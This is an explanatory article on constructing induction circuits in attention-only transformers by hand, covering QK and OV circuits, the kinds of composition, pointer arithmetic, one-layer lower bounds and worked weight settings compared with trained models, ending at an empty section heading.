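# Building transformer circuits by hand and checking them against trained models

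## What an induction circuit does and why people build one by hand

An induction circuit is a mechanism inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, that continues a repeated sequence. If an unusual name occurs once in a text and its first half then appears again, the circuit makes the second half more probable, even if the name never appeared in the training data. The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a collection of model components, plus the connections along which information flows between them, that jointly contribute to some behaviour.

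The idea of an induction circuit comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied trained transformers with two layers or fewer, multiplying the weight matrices together to get products that related tokens directly to tokens. They found that the two-layer models used interactions between heads mostly for induction. Their method was reverse engineering, which starts with trained weights and recovers the algorithm. Someone building a circuit by hand starts with the algorithm, writes weights that carry it out, and works out on paper what the circuit must do. They can then compare a trained model with it.

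### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models of Elhage and colleagues). It assigns every vocabulary entry a probability of being the next token.

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, by looking up a column of an embedding matrix $W_E$. It then keeps one vector per position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Because the vectors have hundreds of dimensions or more, they can hold different pieces of information in different subspaces. At the end, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at each position into logits, one raw score for each vocabulary entry. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating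 each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

With no layers between the embedding and unembedding, a transformer is just the product $W_U W_E$. It predicts the next token from the current token alone, so at best it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". To use earlier text, a transformer needs attention heads, the only components that move information between positions.

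A head has four matrices, for queries, keys, values and output: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Write $x_q$ for the residual stream at the position that receives information and $x_k$ for the residual stream at a position that might supply it. The attention score between them is

$$S(q,k) = x_q^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k .$$

Softmax then turns the scores in each row $q$ into attention weights that sum to one:

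$$A(q,k) = \frac{e^{S(q,k)}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{S(q,j)}} \quad \text{for } k \le q .$$

The restriction $k \le q$ is the causal mask: a position can draw on itself and on what came before, never on what comes after. Finally the head adds to the residual stream at $q$ the vector

$$\text{out}_q = \sum_{k \le q} A(q,k)\, W_O W_V\, x_k .$$

(Implementations also divide the score by the square root of the head's dimension. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) omits that factor because the query or key matrix can absorb it, and the formula above omits it too.)

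The four matrices appear only in two products, which one can study separately. $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. If one records an attention-only transformer's attention weights on some text and holds them fixed, its logits become a linear function of the tokens, which makes them relatively easy to interpret. Both products are large matrices of low rank. In the typical model of Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each of the 12 heads in a layer has only 64, so a head reads from and writes to small parts of the stream.

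Heads in the same layer run independently, and their outputs add up. As *PeekKV* (2026) describes, most open-weight models, including Llama 3 and Qwen, make several query heads share one set of key and value matrices, but the layer's output still splits exactly into a sum with one term per head.

An attention-only transformer has nothing more than this. It leaves out the feed-forward layers (MLPs), which transform each position's vector on its own and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues call this a very dramatic simplification, and they made it partly because they had had much less success understanding MLPs. They also make two much less serious omissions, biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling step before each layer), on the grounds that the neighbouring matrices can absorb nearly all of their effect.

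### The induction rule, step by step

An induction circuit follows the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. When the current token A has occurred before, the circuit finds the token that followed it and predicts that token again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that the name is an analogy to inductive reasoning and stresses that the rule holds whatever A and B are. Unlike a table of common word pairs, the rule therefore works on pairs that were never stored.

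Suppose a model has to predict what comes next in the text "The quick brown fox … the quick brown", where the dots stand for a passage without any of these words.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "fox", it attends to "brown" and copies the identity of "brown" into the residual stream at "fox", in a subspace that the embedding of "fox" does not occupy. The position then stores the current token, "fox", and the previous token, "brown", separately. In the same way, the position of the first "brown" also stores "quick". The head does this whether or not a repetition comes later.

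In the second layer, the induction head at the final "brown" computes its query from that token and its keys from the predecessor stored at each position. The query matches the key at "fox", which has "brown" stored as its predecessor. The first "brown" does not match because its stored predecessor is "quick". The head therefore attends to "fox", copies that token, and raises the logit of "fox".

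If the model now outputs "fox", the next query is "fox", which matches the token that came after "fox" the first time. The same steps repeat through the passage, so two heads that handle only one token at a time can reproduce text of any length.

A head that matches tokens exactly finds no match for the lower-case "the", because most tokenizers treat "The" and "the" as different tokens. Softmax still forces the head's attention weights to sum to one, so the attention has to go somewhere. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, it goes to a start token, a special token placed before the text, from which the head copies almost nothing.

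*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the circuit into five computations: attending to the previous token, copying it, routing the right inputs to the second head, matching, and copying to the output. Verbal descriptions usually leave out the routing step. The second head must build its query from the current token, its key from what the first head wrote, and its value from the attended token itself. If the keys came from the tokens themselves, for instance, the head would attend to the earlier "brown" and predict "brown".

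A second layer is necessary because in the first layer the key at "fox" can depend only on "fox" and its position, so no choice of matrices lets a head's score for "fox" depend on the word before it. A one-layer model can still learn from its training data that "fox" is a plausible word after "brown" and copy "fox" forward on that basis, but it cannot do this for a pair that did not appear in that data.

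Trained models often apply a looser version of the rule. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because it matches on a vowel sound rather than the token. The literal rule is simpler to build, and it is the only version in which "the same token" has an exact meaning.

### Three kinds of composition

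The induction head depends on something that an earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and it comes in three kinds, which Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, defines by the matrix through which the later head reads:

- **Q-composition**: the later head uses the earlier head's output to form its queries, which changes what it attends to from the current position.
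- **K-composition**: the later head uses the earlier head's output to form its keys, which changes which positions match a given query.
- **V-composition**: the later head uses the earlier head's output to form its values, which changes what it moves once it has attended.

The circuit in the fox example uses K-composition. In V-composition, two heads move information one after the other, so the pair behaves like one extra head, called a "virtual attention head", with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern and do not reduce to a single head.

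K-composition also makes attention patterns easy to misread. A plot of the induction head shows a strong link from the second "brown" to "fox". The first "brown" caused that link but gets no attention from this head, so someone who looked only at the plot would miss the previous-token head's role.

### Why write the weights by hand

Together with the 2021 paper, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread published exercises in which the reader writes out the matrices of attention heads entry by entry. The stated aim was to make sure that the reader understands the mechanism "all the way down to individual parameters", without blurring over any confusions. The fox story above leaves out how a head finds the previous position using only a dot product between two vectors, and how much higher the matching score must be than the rest. Anyone filling in the matrices has to work out both. For example,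 suppose one position matches and 999 do not. If the match scores 5 higher than each of the others, softmax gives it only about 13% of the attention. With a lead of 10, it gets about 96%.

A finished construction also proves that the architecture can implement a given behavior. One exercise starts from the observation that small transformers often have several heads that attend to the previous token and none that attends two tokens back. The reader builds two previous-token heads, one in each layer, each with four dimensions in a residual stream of sixteen. The first head copies four dimensions forward by one position. The second copies three new dimensions from the previous token, plus one that the first head had already moved, which has now travelled two positions. Together the heads use seven eighths of their capacity for the previous token and one eighth for the token before that. The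 architecture can therefore copy information from two tokens back without devoting a whole head to it.

The strength of such a proof depends on what counts as doing the task. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* uses a strict standard for yes-or-no functions of a string of bits. A set of heads "exactly represents" a function if comparing a fixed readout of their combined output with a threshold gives the function's value. An induction circuit can usually meet only a weaker standard, because softmax always gives the wrong positions some weight.

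A hand-built circuit also makes predictions that are much easier to disprove than "the model notices repetition", which is compatible with almost any result. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses the standard test, in which a start token is followed by a block of *n* random tokens and then by the same block again. At position *t* in the second copy, an induction head must attend to position *t* − *n* + 1. With a block of four, the sixth token, not counting the start token, must attend to the third. A head that attends to the second has found the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it, so it is not an induction head, even if it detects repetition well. Elhage and colleagues thought random tokens were likely the hardest test for these heads, because ordinary statistics about which word follows which don't help.

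### Can do, behaves like, works like

It is easy to slide from a successful construction to a conclusion about trained models. Three claims need separate evidence:

1. A transformer can do this.
2. A trained model behaves like this.
3. A trained model works like this.

Hand-built weights that work prove that a transformer can run the induction rule, but they don't show whether training ever produces such weights.

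To check whether a trained model *behaves* like the construction, researchers run both on the same input and compare the results. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by behaviour alone. On a repeated random sequence, it must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise the logit of that token. This definition works for models far too large to analyse by multiplying out their matrices, but it covers only the inputs in the test. Luger and colleagues warn that a head's behaviour on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

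A trained model *works* like the construction only if its intermediate steps match, and the evidence on that is mixed so far. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a small model whose first-layer heads became previous-token heads and whose second-layer heads became induction heads, as in the fox example. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examined a trained model that showed the signs of an induction head that reproduces how often each state followed the current one. But the traced route into the second layer's queries and keys ran through an MLP, where the usual account has a direct path. An attention-only construction has no MLP to compare with this one.

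Even without MLPs, different circuits can produce the same output. The Anthropic exercises contain two algorithms for induction, both of which predict "fox". One is the circuit described above. In the other, the first head finds the earlier copy of the current token and fetches its *position*, and the second head attends to the token right after it.

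## Choosing the algorithm before choosing the weights

In the K-composition circuit for induction, the first head moves a token's identity. In the other algorithm, which the exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread call pointer arithmetic, the first head moves a position. The second head adds one to that position to form its query, so this is Q-composition.

A plot of first-layer attention shows which of the two algorithms a model uses. At the second "brown", the first head attends to "quick" under K-composition and to the earlier "brown" under pointer arithmetic.

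### Pointer arithmetic, matrix by matrix

Pointer arithmetic needs a way to write a position as a vector so that a matrix can add one to it. The exercises use pairs of cosines and sines with different frequencies $\alpha_i$:

$$u(n) = (\cos \alpha_0 n,\ \sin \alpha_0 n,\ \cos \alpha_1 n,\ \sin \alpha_1 n,\ \ldots)$$

Each pair is a point on a circle, and going one token further in the text turns it by the angle $\alpha_i$. The dot product of two position vectors therefore depends only on the distance between them, $u(a)\cdot u(b) = \sum_i \cos(\alpha_i(a-b))$, and is greatest when $a=b$. (This takes every pair to have length one; in the exercises the lengths vary.) Moving a position forward by one is a two-dimensional rotation of each pair:

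$$R_i = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha_i & -\sin\alpha_i \\ \sin\alpha_i & \cos\alpha_i \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $R$ denote all these rotations together, so that $R\,u(n) = u(n+1)$ and $R^{-1}u(n) = u(n-1)$. Let $P$ be the matrix that reads the position pairs out of the residual stream, and let $C$ be the matrix that reads the directions along which token embeddings vary most.

These pieces give three simple heads. If $W_Q = W_K = P$, every position attends to itself. If $W_Q = R^{-1}P$ and $W_K = P$, the score peaks at $k = q-1$, which makes a previous-token head. If $W_Q = W_K = C$, every position attends to all positions that hold the same token, including itself.

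The last of these is nearly what pointer arithmetic needs from its first head, except that the current token is always a perfect match for itself. The exercises fix this by stacking a position term under the content term, with a minus sign:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ \lambda P \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ -P \end{pmatrix}, \quad S(q,k) = (Cx_q)\cdot(Cx_k) - \lambda \sum_i \cos(\alpha_i(q-k)).$$

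The weight $\lambda$ needs some tuning. If it is too small, the head still gives much of its attention to the current token. If it is too large, the position term outweighs the content term, and the head attends to whatever token is where the cosines are most negative.

The first head's value matrix reads the eight largest position dimensions of the attended token, and its output matrix writes them into an empty part of the residual stream. The second head uses $W_Q = RV$, where $V$ reads that part of the stream, and $W_K = P$, where $P$ now reads the same eight position dimensions. If the first head fetched position $j$, the second head's score for position $k$ is $\sum_i \cos(\alpha_i(j+1-k))$, which peaks at $k=j+1$.

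In the fox example, suppose the first "brown" is at position 3, "fox" is at 4, and the second "brown" is at 20. At position 20, the first head attends to position 3 and stores $u(3)$. The second head rotates this into $u(4)$, attends to "fox", and copies the token with an ordinary OV circuit.

The choice of frequencies matters too. With a single frequency of 1 radian per position, the next position scores 0.54 against 1 for an exact match, which is a workable gap. But a position 44 tokens away scores 0.9998, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns. Adding a second pair at 0.1 radians per position separates that position from the exact match, but leaves a near-tie at a distance of 63. With more pairs, the near-ties occur at greater distances.

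Two earlier occurrences cause a worse problem. Suppose "brown" occurred at positions 3 and 9, with different successors. The first head splits its attention and stores the average of $u(3)$ and $u(9)$. For any pair that turns less than half a circle between the two positions, that average points towards $u(6)$, so the second head's query points towards position 7, which followed neither occurrence. Only the faster pairs can correct this. K-composition avoids the problem because each candidate position stores its own predecessor, and the second head compares each one separately with the current token. It also needs no self-penalty, since the current position stores "quick" as its predecessor and so doesn't match "brown".

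### The position encoding usually decides

Pointer arithmetic works only if the value matrix can read a token's position. That holds when the model adds position vectors to the embeddings at the start, as above. Many models handle position differently. Rotary encoding, a common scheme, rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position and leaves the residual stream alone. As *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)* sets out, the score becomes

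$$S(q,k) = x_q^\top W_Q^\top\, R_{k-q}\, W_K\, x_k ,$$

where $R_{k-q}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions. Position enters the score and nothing else. The value matrix receives $x_k$, which contains no position, so the first head has no pointer to fetch. The same goes for schemes that add a number to the score for each distance, and for a setting in the TransformerLens software library, described in *Induction heads—illustrated*, which adds position vectors only to the inputs of the query and key matrices.

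K-composition still works after all of these changes because it uses position only to find the previous token. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough for one-token induction, and that the second layer needs no position information. The first layer doesn't strictly need a position encoding either. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) points out that a first-layer head that can attend only to position $i-1$ is enough.

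A model could get around the restriction by computing positions itself and writing them into the residual stream. For example, a head that attends equally to everything so far gives the start token a weight of $1/n$ at the $n$-th position, which reveals $n$. Pointer arithmetic could then proceed, but the circuit would need at least one extra layer. *Induction heads—illustrated* mentions rederived positions as a theoretical route, but its author knew of no evidence that any model uses them for induction. The same post says that Q-composition induction heads seem to form less easily than K-composition ones, partly because of these architectural details. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the algebra. Someone building a circuit to compare with a current language model should start with K-composition.

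### Why one ordinary layer is not enough

A big enough single layer could still succeed, even though its key at "fox" cannot depend on "brown". It could pack the entire text into the vector at the last position, and the output stage could then look up the answer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, worked out how big such a layer would have to be.

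Their task requires the layer to output, at every position, exactly the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. The theorem covers a single layer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision. If such a layer solves the task for all sequences of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols, then $hmp = \Omega(n)$, so the product grows at least in proportion to $n$. The queries, keys and values may be any functions of token and position, and the output stage may be any function, so adding an MLP after the attention layer does not help.

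The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ and needs to find out the bit $f_{i^*}$. If only Alice may send, she has to send at least $k$ bits, because she doesn't know which one he needs. Now interleave their data into one sequence:

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \ldots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e_i$ to 0. The last token is also "?", and its only earlier occurrence is at $e_{i^*}$, which is followed by $f_{i^*}$. A transformer that does induction therefore outputs $f_{i^*}$, the bit Bob needs.

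Bob can compute the output at the last position himself if Alice tells him how her tokens contribute to each head. Softmax attention is a weighted average, so she only needs to send the weighted average of her value vectors and the logarithm of her total weight. That takes on the order of $mp$ bits per head, or $hmp$ bits in total. The message must contain at least $k$ bits, and $n = 2k+1$, so the bound follows. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and about $\log n$ bits of precision, which is why Sanford and colleagues call the gap exponential.

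The theorem constrains real models less than its title suggests. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has $hmp = 147{,}456$, so the bound does not rule out induction on a text of a few thousand tokens. Real one-layer models more likely fail at induction because an ordinary head has no convenient way to pack and unpack a text like this, and training doesn't find an inconvenient one. Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in their one-layer models.

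They also tested the explanation by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key just before it:

$$k_j' = w\,k_j + (1-w)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $w$ between 0 and 1 separately for each head. With $w$ close to 0, "fox" carries the key of "brown", and a query from the second "brown" finds it directly. (At $w = 1/2$ the query would match "fox" and both copies of "brown" equally well.) One-layer models with smeared keys did improve substantially at using earlier text, as ordinary one-layer models do not, and deeper models improved earlier in training. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which assumes that each key depends on one token. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proposes a related change that treats keys and values separately, also so that a single layer can do induction. Smearing amounts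 to building the previous-token head into the architecture. A hand-built circuit that relies on it is simpler, but it models a different machine.

### Matching on one token or several

The induction rule does not specify what to do when a token has occurred twice with different successors. A plain one-token head gives every match the same score, so softmax splits the attention equally among the matches and the head favors the most frequent successor. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice before it first comes before "Potter", so a one-token head would wrongly favor "Dursley" the third time. Olsson and colleagues found that their model became worse at predicting this "Potter" during the stretch of training in which induction heads form.

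A builder who wants a single answer has to add a rule for choosing among successors. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives constructions for choosing the most frequent successor or the most recent one. The most-frequent construction counts every pair of tokens and compares the counts in a feed-forward layer, so an attention-only transformer cannot use it as it stands. The most-recent construction adds a tiny bias to the attention scores that depends on position $j$ through $1/(j+1)$. Around position 1,000, the biases at neighbouring positions differ by about a millionth, so the head has to multiply its scores by around ten million to separate them clearly. Trained heads need not favour the most recent successor so strongly. The post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* reports only a slight preference for later successors in a two-layer attention-only model.

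The other option is to match on more of the text. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, give explicit weights for a two-layer circuit that matches the last $c$ tokens. The first layer has $c$ heads, which copy forward the tokens one, two and up to $c$ positions back, each into its own block. The second layer has one head, with the score

$$S(q,k) = \sum_{r=1}^{c} \beta_r\,[\,t_{q-r+1} = t_{k-r}\,],$$

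where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, the bracket is 1 if the two tokens are equal and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_r$ is the score gain for that match. Each matching token multiplies a position's attention weight by $e^{\beta_r}$, so a partial match still counts for something. For $c=1$ this is the ordinary induction circuit.

Yang and colleagues' running example, the string ACABDACDCA, distinguishes the designs well. The table gives the prediction at the last C and the last A. The last row applies the formula of D'Angelo and colleagues with equal, very large gains.

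| Design | After …ACDC | After …CDCA |
|---|---|---|
| One token, plain softmax | A ½, D ½ | C ⅔, B ⅓ |
| One token, most recent | D | C |
| One token, most frequent | A (tie with D, broken alphabetically) | C |
| Two tokens, exact match only | no match | B |
| Two tokens, partial matches allowed | A, C and D, ⅓ each | B |

At the final A, one-token matching favours C, because A came before C twice and before B once. Two-token matching predicts B, the only token that followed "CA", if the gain is high enough. With $\beta = 1$ for both tokens, B gets 41% and C 30%, but below $\beta \approx 0.69$, C is ahead. At the last C there is no earlier "DC", so the soft version uses partial matches. One is "DA", which matches only the older token and adds weight to the prediction C. A builder who finds that unreasonable can reduce the relative weight of such matches by making $\beta_1$ larger than $\beta_2$.

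Trained models do some of this. The transformers that D'Angelo and colleagues trained developed the same attention patterns as their construction. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found induction heads in large models that use longer contexts to pick the right successor.

Matching more tokens takes more heads or more of another resource, such as layers. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves a lower bound for attention-only models, under an assumption about their attention patterns. If the product of (number of heads + 1) over all layers before the last is at most $c-2$, the last layer cannot match $c$ tokens. A two-layer model therefore needs at least eight heads in its first layer to match ten tokens. With three layers, two heads in each of the first two are enough to satisfy the bound.

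With MLPs, the same paper's construction needs only three layers of one head each, for any $c$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers of one head each, using an MLP, layer normalisation and relative positions. Its first head gives the token $i$ positions back a weight proportional to $3^i$, so that one vector records the preceding tokens and their order. The MLP computes the corresponding vector for the text that ends at the current token, and the second head compares the two by the cosine of the angle between them. Using fewer heads this way requires more precision. If ten tokens are all different and only the most recent fails to match, the cosine drops by about two billionths, so the gain must be in the billions. The paper also proves that gradient descent finds the solution, but only for $c=1$ and in a simplified model.

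A circuit that only has to continue a repeated random block of tokens can match on one token, as long as no token appears twice within the block. If one does, the circuit will split its attention at some positions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random block of 50 contains a duplicate about 2% of the time, and a block of 500 about 92% of the time.

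## Setting the weights of a two-layer induction circuit

The exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread end with the K-composition circuit. The reader has to find all four matrices of the first head and the query and key matrices of the second, and the exercises include no solution. A solution is easiest to check on a very small case, such as a vocabulary of five tokens (A, B, C, D and a start token) with the input "start A B C D A". After the second A, the circuit should predict B.

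### Giving each kind of information its own block

A one-hot vector has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. Its dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with any other one-hot vector is 0, so a head can use the dot product to test whether two of them match. The example uses one-hot vectors of length five for tokens and length six for positions, which run from 0 to 5.

The residual stream has 21 dimensions, divided into four blocks:

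| Block | Dimensions | What fills it | Contents at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| token | 5 | embedding | B |
| position | 6 | embedding | 2 |
| previous token | 5 | first head | A |
| output | 5 | second head | the circuit's prediction |

Training can produce a similar layout. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a two-layer attention-only model with one-hot tokens and positions. Only four subspaces of the model's residual stream are ever active, and each head writes to its own subspace.

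To read a block, a head multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that keeps that block and drops the rest:

$$\Pi_{\text{tok}} = (I_5\;\,0\;\,0\;\,0),\quad \Pi_{\text{pos}} = (0\;\,I_6\;\,0\;\,0),\quad \Pi_{\text{prev}} = (0\;\,0\;\,I_5\;\,0),\quad \Pi_{\text{out}} = (0\;\,0\;\,0\;\,I_5).$$

Here $I_5$ and $I_6$ are identity matrices. The transpose of each matrix does the reverse, writing a short vector into its block.

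### The eight matrices

The first head has to attend from each position to the one before it. Pointer arithmetic used a rotation to move a position by one. With one-hot positions, the same job falls to a shift matrix, which turns the vector for position $i$ into the vector for position $i-1$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

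The first head's matrices are then

$$W_Q^1 = \beta_{\text{prev}}\, M\, \Pi_{\text{pos}}, \quad W_K^1 = \Pi_{\text{pos}}, \quad W_V^1 = \Pi_{\text{tok}}, \quad W_O^1 = \Pi_{\text{prev}}^\top .$$

At position 2, for example, the query is $\beta_{\text{prev}}$ times the one-hot vector for position 1, so it matches the key at position 1, where the token is A. The value matrix reads A from the token block there, and the output matrix writes it into the previous-token block at position 2.

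The second head compares the current token with the predecessor stored at each position:

$$W_Q^2 = \beta\, \Pi_{\text{tok}}, \quad W_K^2 = \Pi_{\text{prev}}, \quad W_V^2 = \Pi_{\text{tok}}, \quad W_O^2 = \gamma\, \Pi_{\text{out}}^\top .$$

The unembedding reads the result:

$$W_U = \Pi_{\text{out}} .$$

The three numbers $\beta_{\text{prev}}$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are still free. The first two are the score gains of the two heads, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the second head's output affects the logits. Software that divides scores by the square root of the head's dimension needs gains larger by that same factor, which is 8 for a head with 64 dimensions.

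The task can be done with fewer than four blocks. *How Transformers Get Rich* gives a construction whose residual stream is only twice as wide as its input vectors. The query and key matrices of its first head are zero, so the head finds the previous token using only a relative-position term in the attention score.

Another drawback of the shift matrix is that it lists positions one by one, so this circuit cannot handle a seventh token. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, avoid this by adding to each key a vector for its distance from the query. Every token's query then matches the vector that means "one back", and the same weights work at any position. Their table lists tokens instead of positions, so the first head fails on any token missing from it. They also prove that a three-layer transformer can do induction without position encoding.

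### Running it on "start A B C D A"

Suppose for now that $\beta_{\text{prev}}$ is so large that the first head attends only to the previous position. Position 0 has no previous position, so there the head attends to the start token itself and stores "start" as the token's predecessor. The table gives the second head's scores and attention weights at the final A.

| Position | Token | Stored predecessor | Score | Attention at β = 2 | Attention at β = 10 |
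|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 0 | 0.081 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | A | start | 0 | 0.081 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | B | A | β | 0.596 | 0.9998 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.081 | 0.00005 |
| 4 | D | C | 0 | 0.081 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | A | D | 0 | 0.081 | 0.00005 |

One position out of six matches. It contributes $e^\beta$ to the softmax, and each of the other five contributes $e^0 = 1$, so the match gets

$$\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + 5}.$$

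With $n$ visible positions and one match, the same argument gives

$$A_{\text{match}} = \frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + n - 1}, \qquad \beta = \ln\frac{p\,(n-1)}{1-p},$$

where the second formula gives the gain that puts a share $p$ of the attention on the match. For 99% at $n = 1000$, it gives $\ln(99 \times 999) \approx 11.5$. The required gain grows only with the logarithm of the length, so doubling a long input adds about 0.69.

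The first head follows the same formula, and its errors carry over into the second. If both gains are 2, what position 2 stores is only 79% A, mixed with some of the start token and B. The other positions also store small amounts of A. Together, these errors lower the second head's attention to the match from 0.596 to about 0.44. With both gains at 10, the loss is negligible.

Wang and Sato work out this leakage for a circuit in which every gain is 1. At position $t$, the first head puts only $e/(t+e-1)$ of its attention on the previous token, or 2.7% at position 100, so the record of the predecessor is weaker at later positions. But a later successor of the same token also has an advantage, because the first head at that position attends weakly to the earlier occurrence too. By their formula, if a token has successors at positions 100 and 120, the later one gets the higher score, but if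 they are at 100 and 150, the earlier one does. When both attention gains are large, only the number of occurrences matters, not their position. A trained model's preference for earlier or later successors could therefore come from a previous-token head that spreads its attention over other tokens, without any separate rule about recency.

### From attention to probabilities

At $\beta = 10$ the second head copies B almost perfectly. The output block then holds $0.9998\,\gamma$ for B and nearly 0 for the other four tokens, and $W_U$ passes these numbers on as logits. With $\gamma = 1$, the probability of B is

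$$\frac{e^{0.9998}}{e^{0.9998} + 4} \approx 0.40 .$$

The head puts almost all of its attention on the right position, but the model still gives B a probability of only 40%. The final softmax works like the one inside the head, with vocabulary size in place of context length. With $\gamma = 10$, the probability of B rises to 99.98%. With a vocabulary of 50,000, reaching 99% requires $\gamma \approx 15.4$, even with perfect attention.

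A large $\gamma$ can also make up for weak attention. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 10$, B has a logit of 5.96, A has 1.61 because it gets attention at two positions, and the other three tokens have 0.81 each. B's probability is 97%, although its position gets only 60% of the attention. Someone who compares only the final probabilities with those of a trained model could therefore miss a large difference in attention.

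A real model also knows which tokens usually follow which. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, store this knowledge in a feed-forward layer as the logarithm of each token's usual probability after the current one. In an attention-only transformer, the unembedding can do it by also reading the token block:

$$W_U = \Pi_{\text{out}} + L\,\Pi_{\text{tok}}, \qquad L_{v,q} = \log \pi(v \mid q),$$

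where $\pi(v \mid q)$ is the usual probability of $v$ after $q$. A perfect match then multiplies the odds of the copied token by $e^\gamma$. Wang and Sato point out that stored knowledge easily wins if the gain is small: a usual probability of 0.1 contributes −2.3 to a logit, while an induction head with $\gamma = 1$ adds at most 1. A pair that never occurs in training is worse, since $\log 0$ is minus infinity and no gain can overcome it. They replace zero with a small number. If that number is one in a million, the circuit needs $\gamma \approx 13.8$ to bring the odds up to about even.

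The plain version of $W_U$ ignores the token block, so the current token has no direct effect on the prediction. Theia Vogel's post *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes a model without that separation, which continues the string "aabaab…". It has a simplified GPT-2 architecture with one layer, one head and eight dimensions (five for positions, two for tokens and one as scratch space). The head splits its attention equally between the current token and the previous one. The value matrix turns "a" into 1 and "b" into −1, so two a's average to 1 and a mixed pair averages to 0. The output matrix turns 1 into a prediction of "b" and 0 into a prediction of "a".

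As in GPT-2, the unembedding reuses the token embeddings. The one-hot vector of the current token is still in the residual stream, so it adds 1 to that token's logit and pushes the model towards repeating it. Vogel scales the head's output by 1024 to make the added 1 negligible, and uses the same constant in the queries, where it makes each matching score about 362. The model then gets all 27 test predictions right.

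Constants this large suit a demonstration, but they make every probability practically 0 or 1, and nothing about the size of a trained model's gains can then be compared. The model also has no induction circuit. Given "bbbbb", it continues with "aabaab…", because the pattern is in the weights and a different pattern in the input cannot change it. (Vogel also removed layer normalisation, which would have turned the tidy ones and zeros into numbers such as 1.732 and −0.577.)

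### Without a start token

When the circuit runs on "A B C D A" without the start token, the first position has nothing before it, so the first head attends to the A at that position and stores A as its own predecessor. The second A then matches both B, which did follow an A, and the first A, which is wrongly marked as following one. The two matches get equal attention, and at $\beta = \gamma = 10$ the circuit gives A and B just under 50% each.

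Wang and Sato's formula for large gains contains this error as a separate term. For a current token $q$, let $f(v)$ be the number of times that $v$ has followed $q$, and let $z_1$ be the first token of the input. The share of attention that goes towards predicting $v$ is

$$\frac{f(v) + [v = q]\,[z_1 = q]}{\sum_{v'} f(v') + [z_1 = q]},$$

where a bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The error occurs only when the current token is the same as the first token of the input, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the input is "A B C D A B C D A", the third A finds two B's and one false match, so A gets a third of the attention. In a test on repeated sequences this would look like a weakness at one particular token of the block, and someone might waste time looking for its cause in the data.

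A start token fixes this because it occupies position 0 and never occurs again. Position 0 still stores its own token as its predecessor, but no later query matches that token. If the builder cannot add a start token, they can have the second head's keys also read the position block and use it to give position 0 a large negative score.

### When nothing matches

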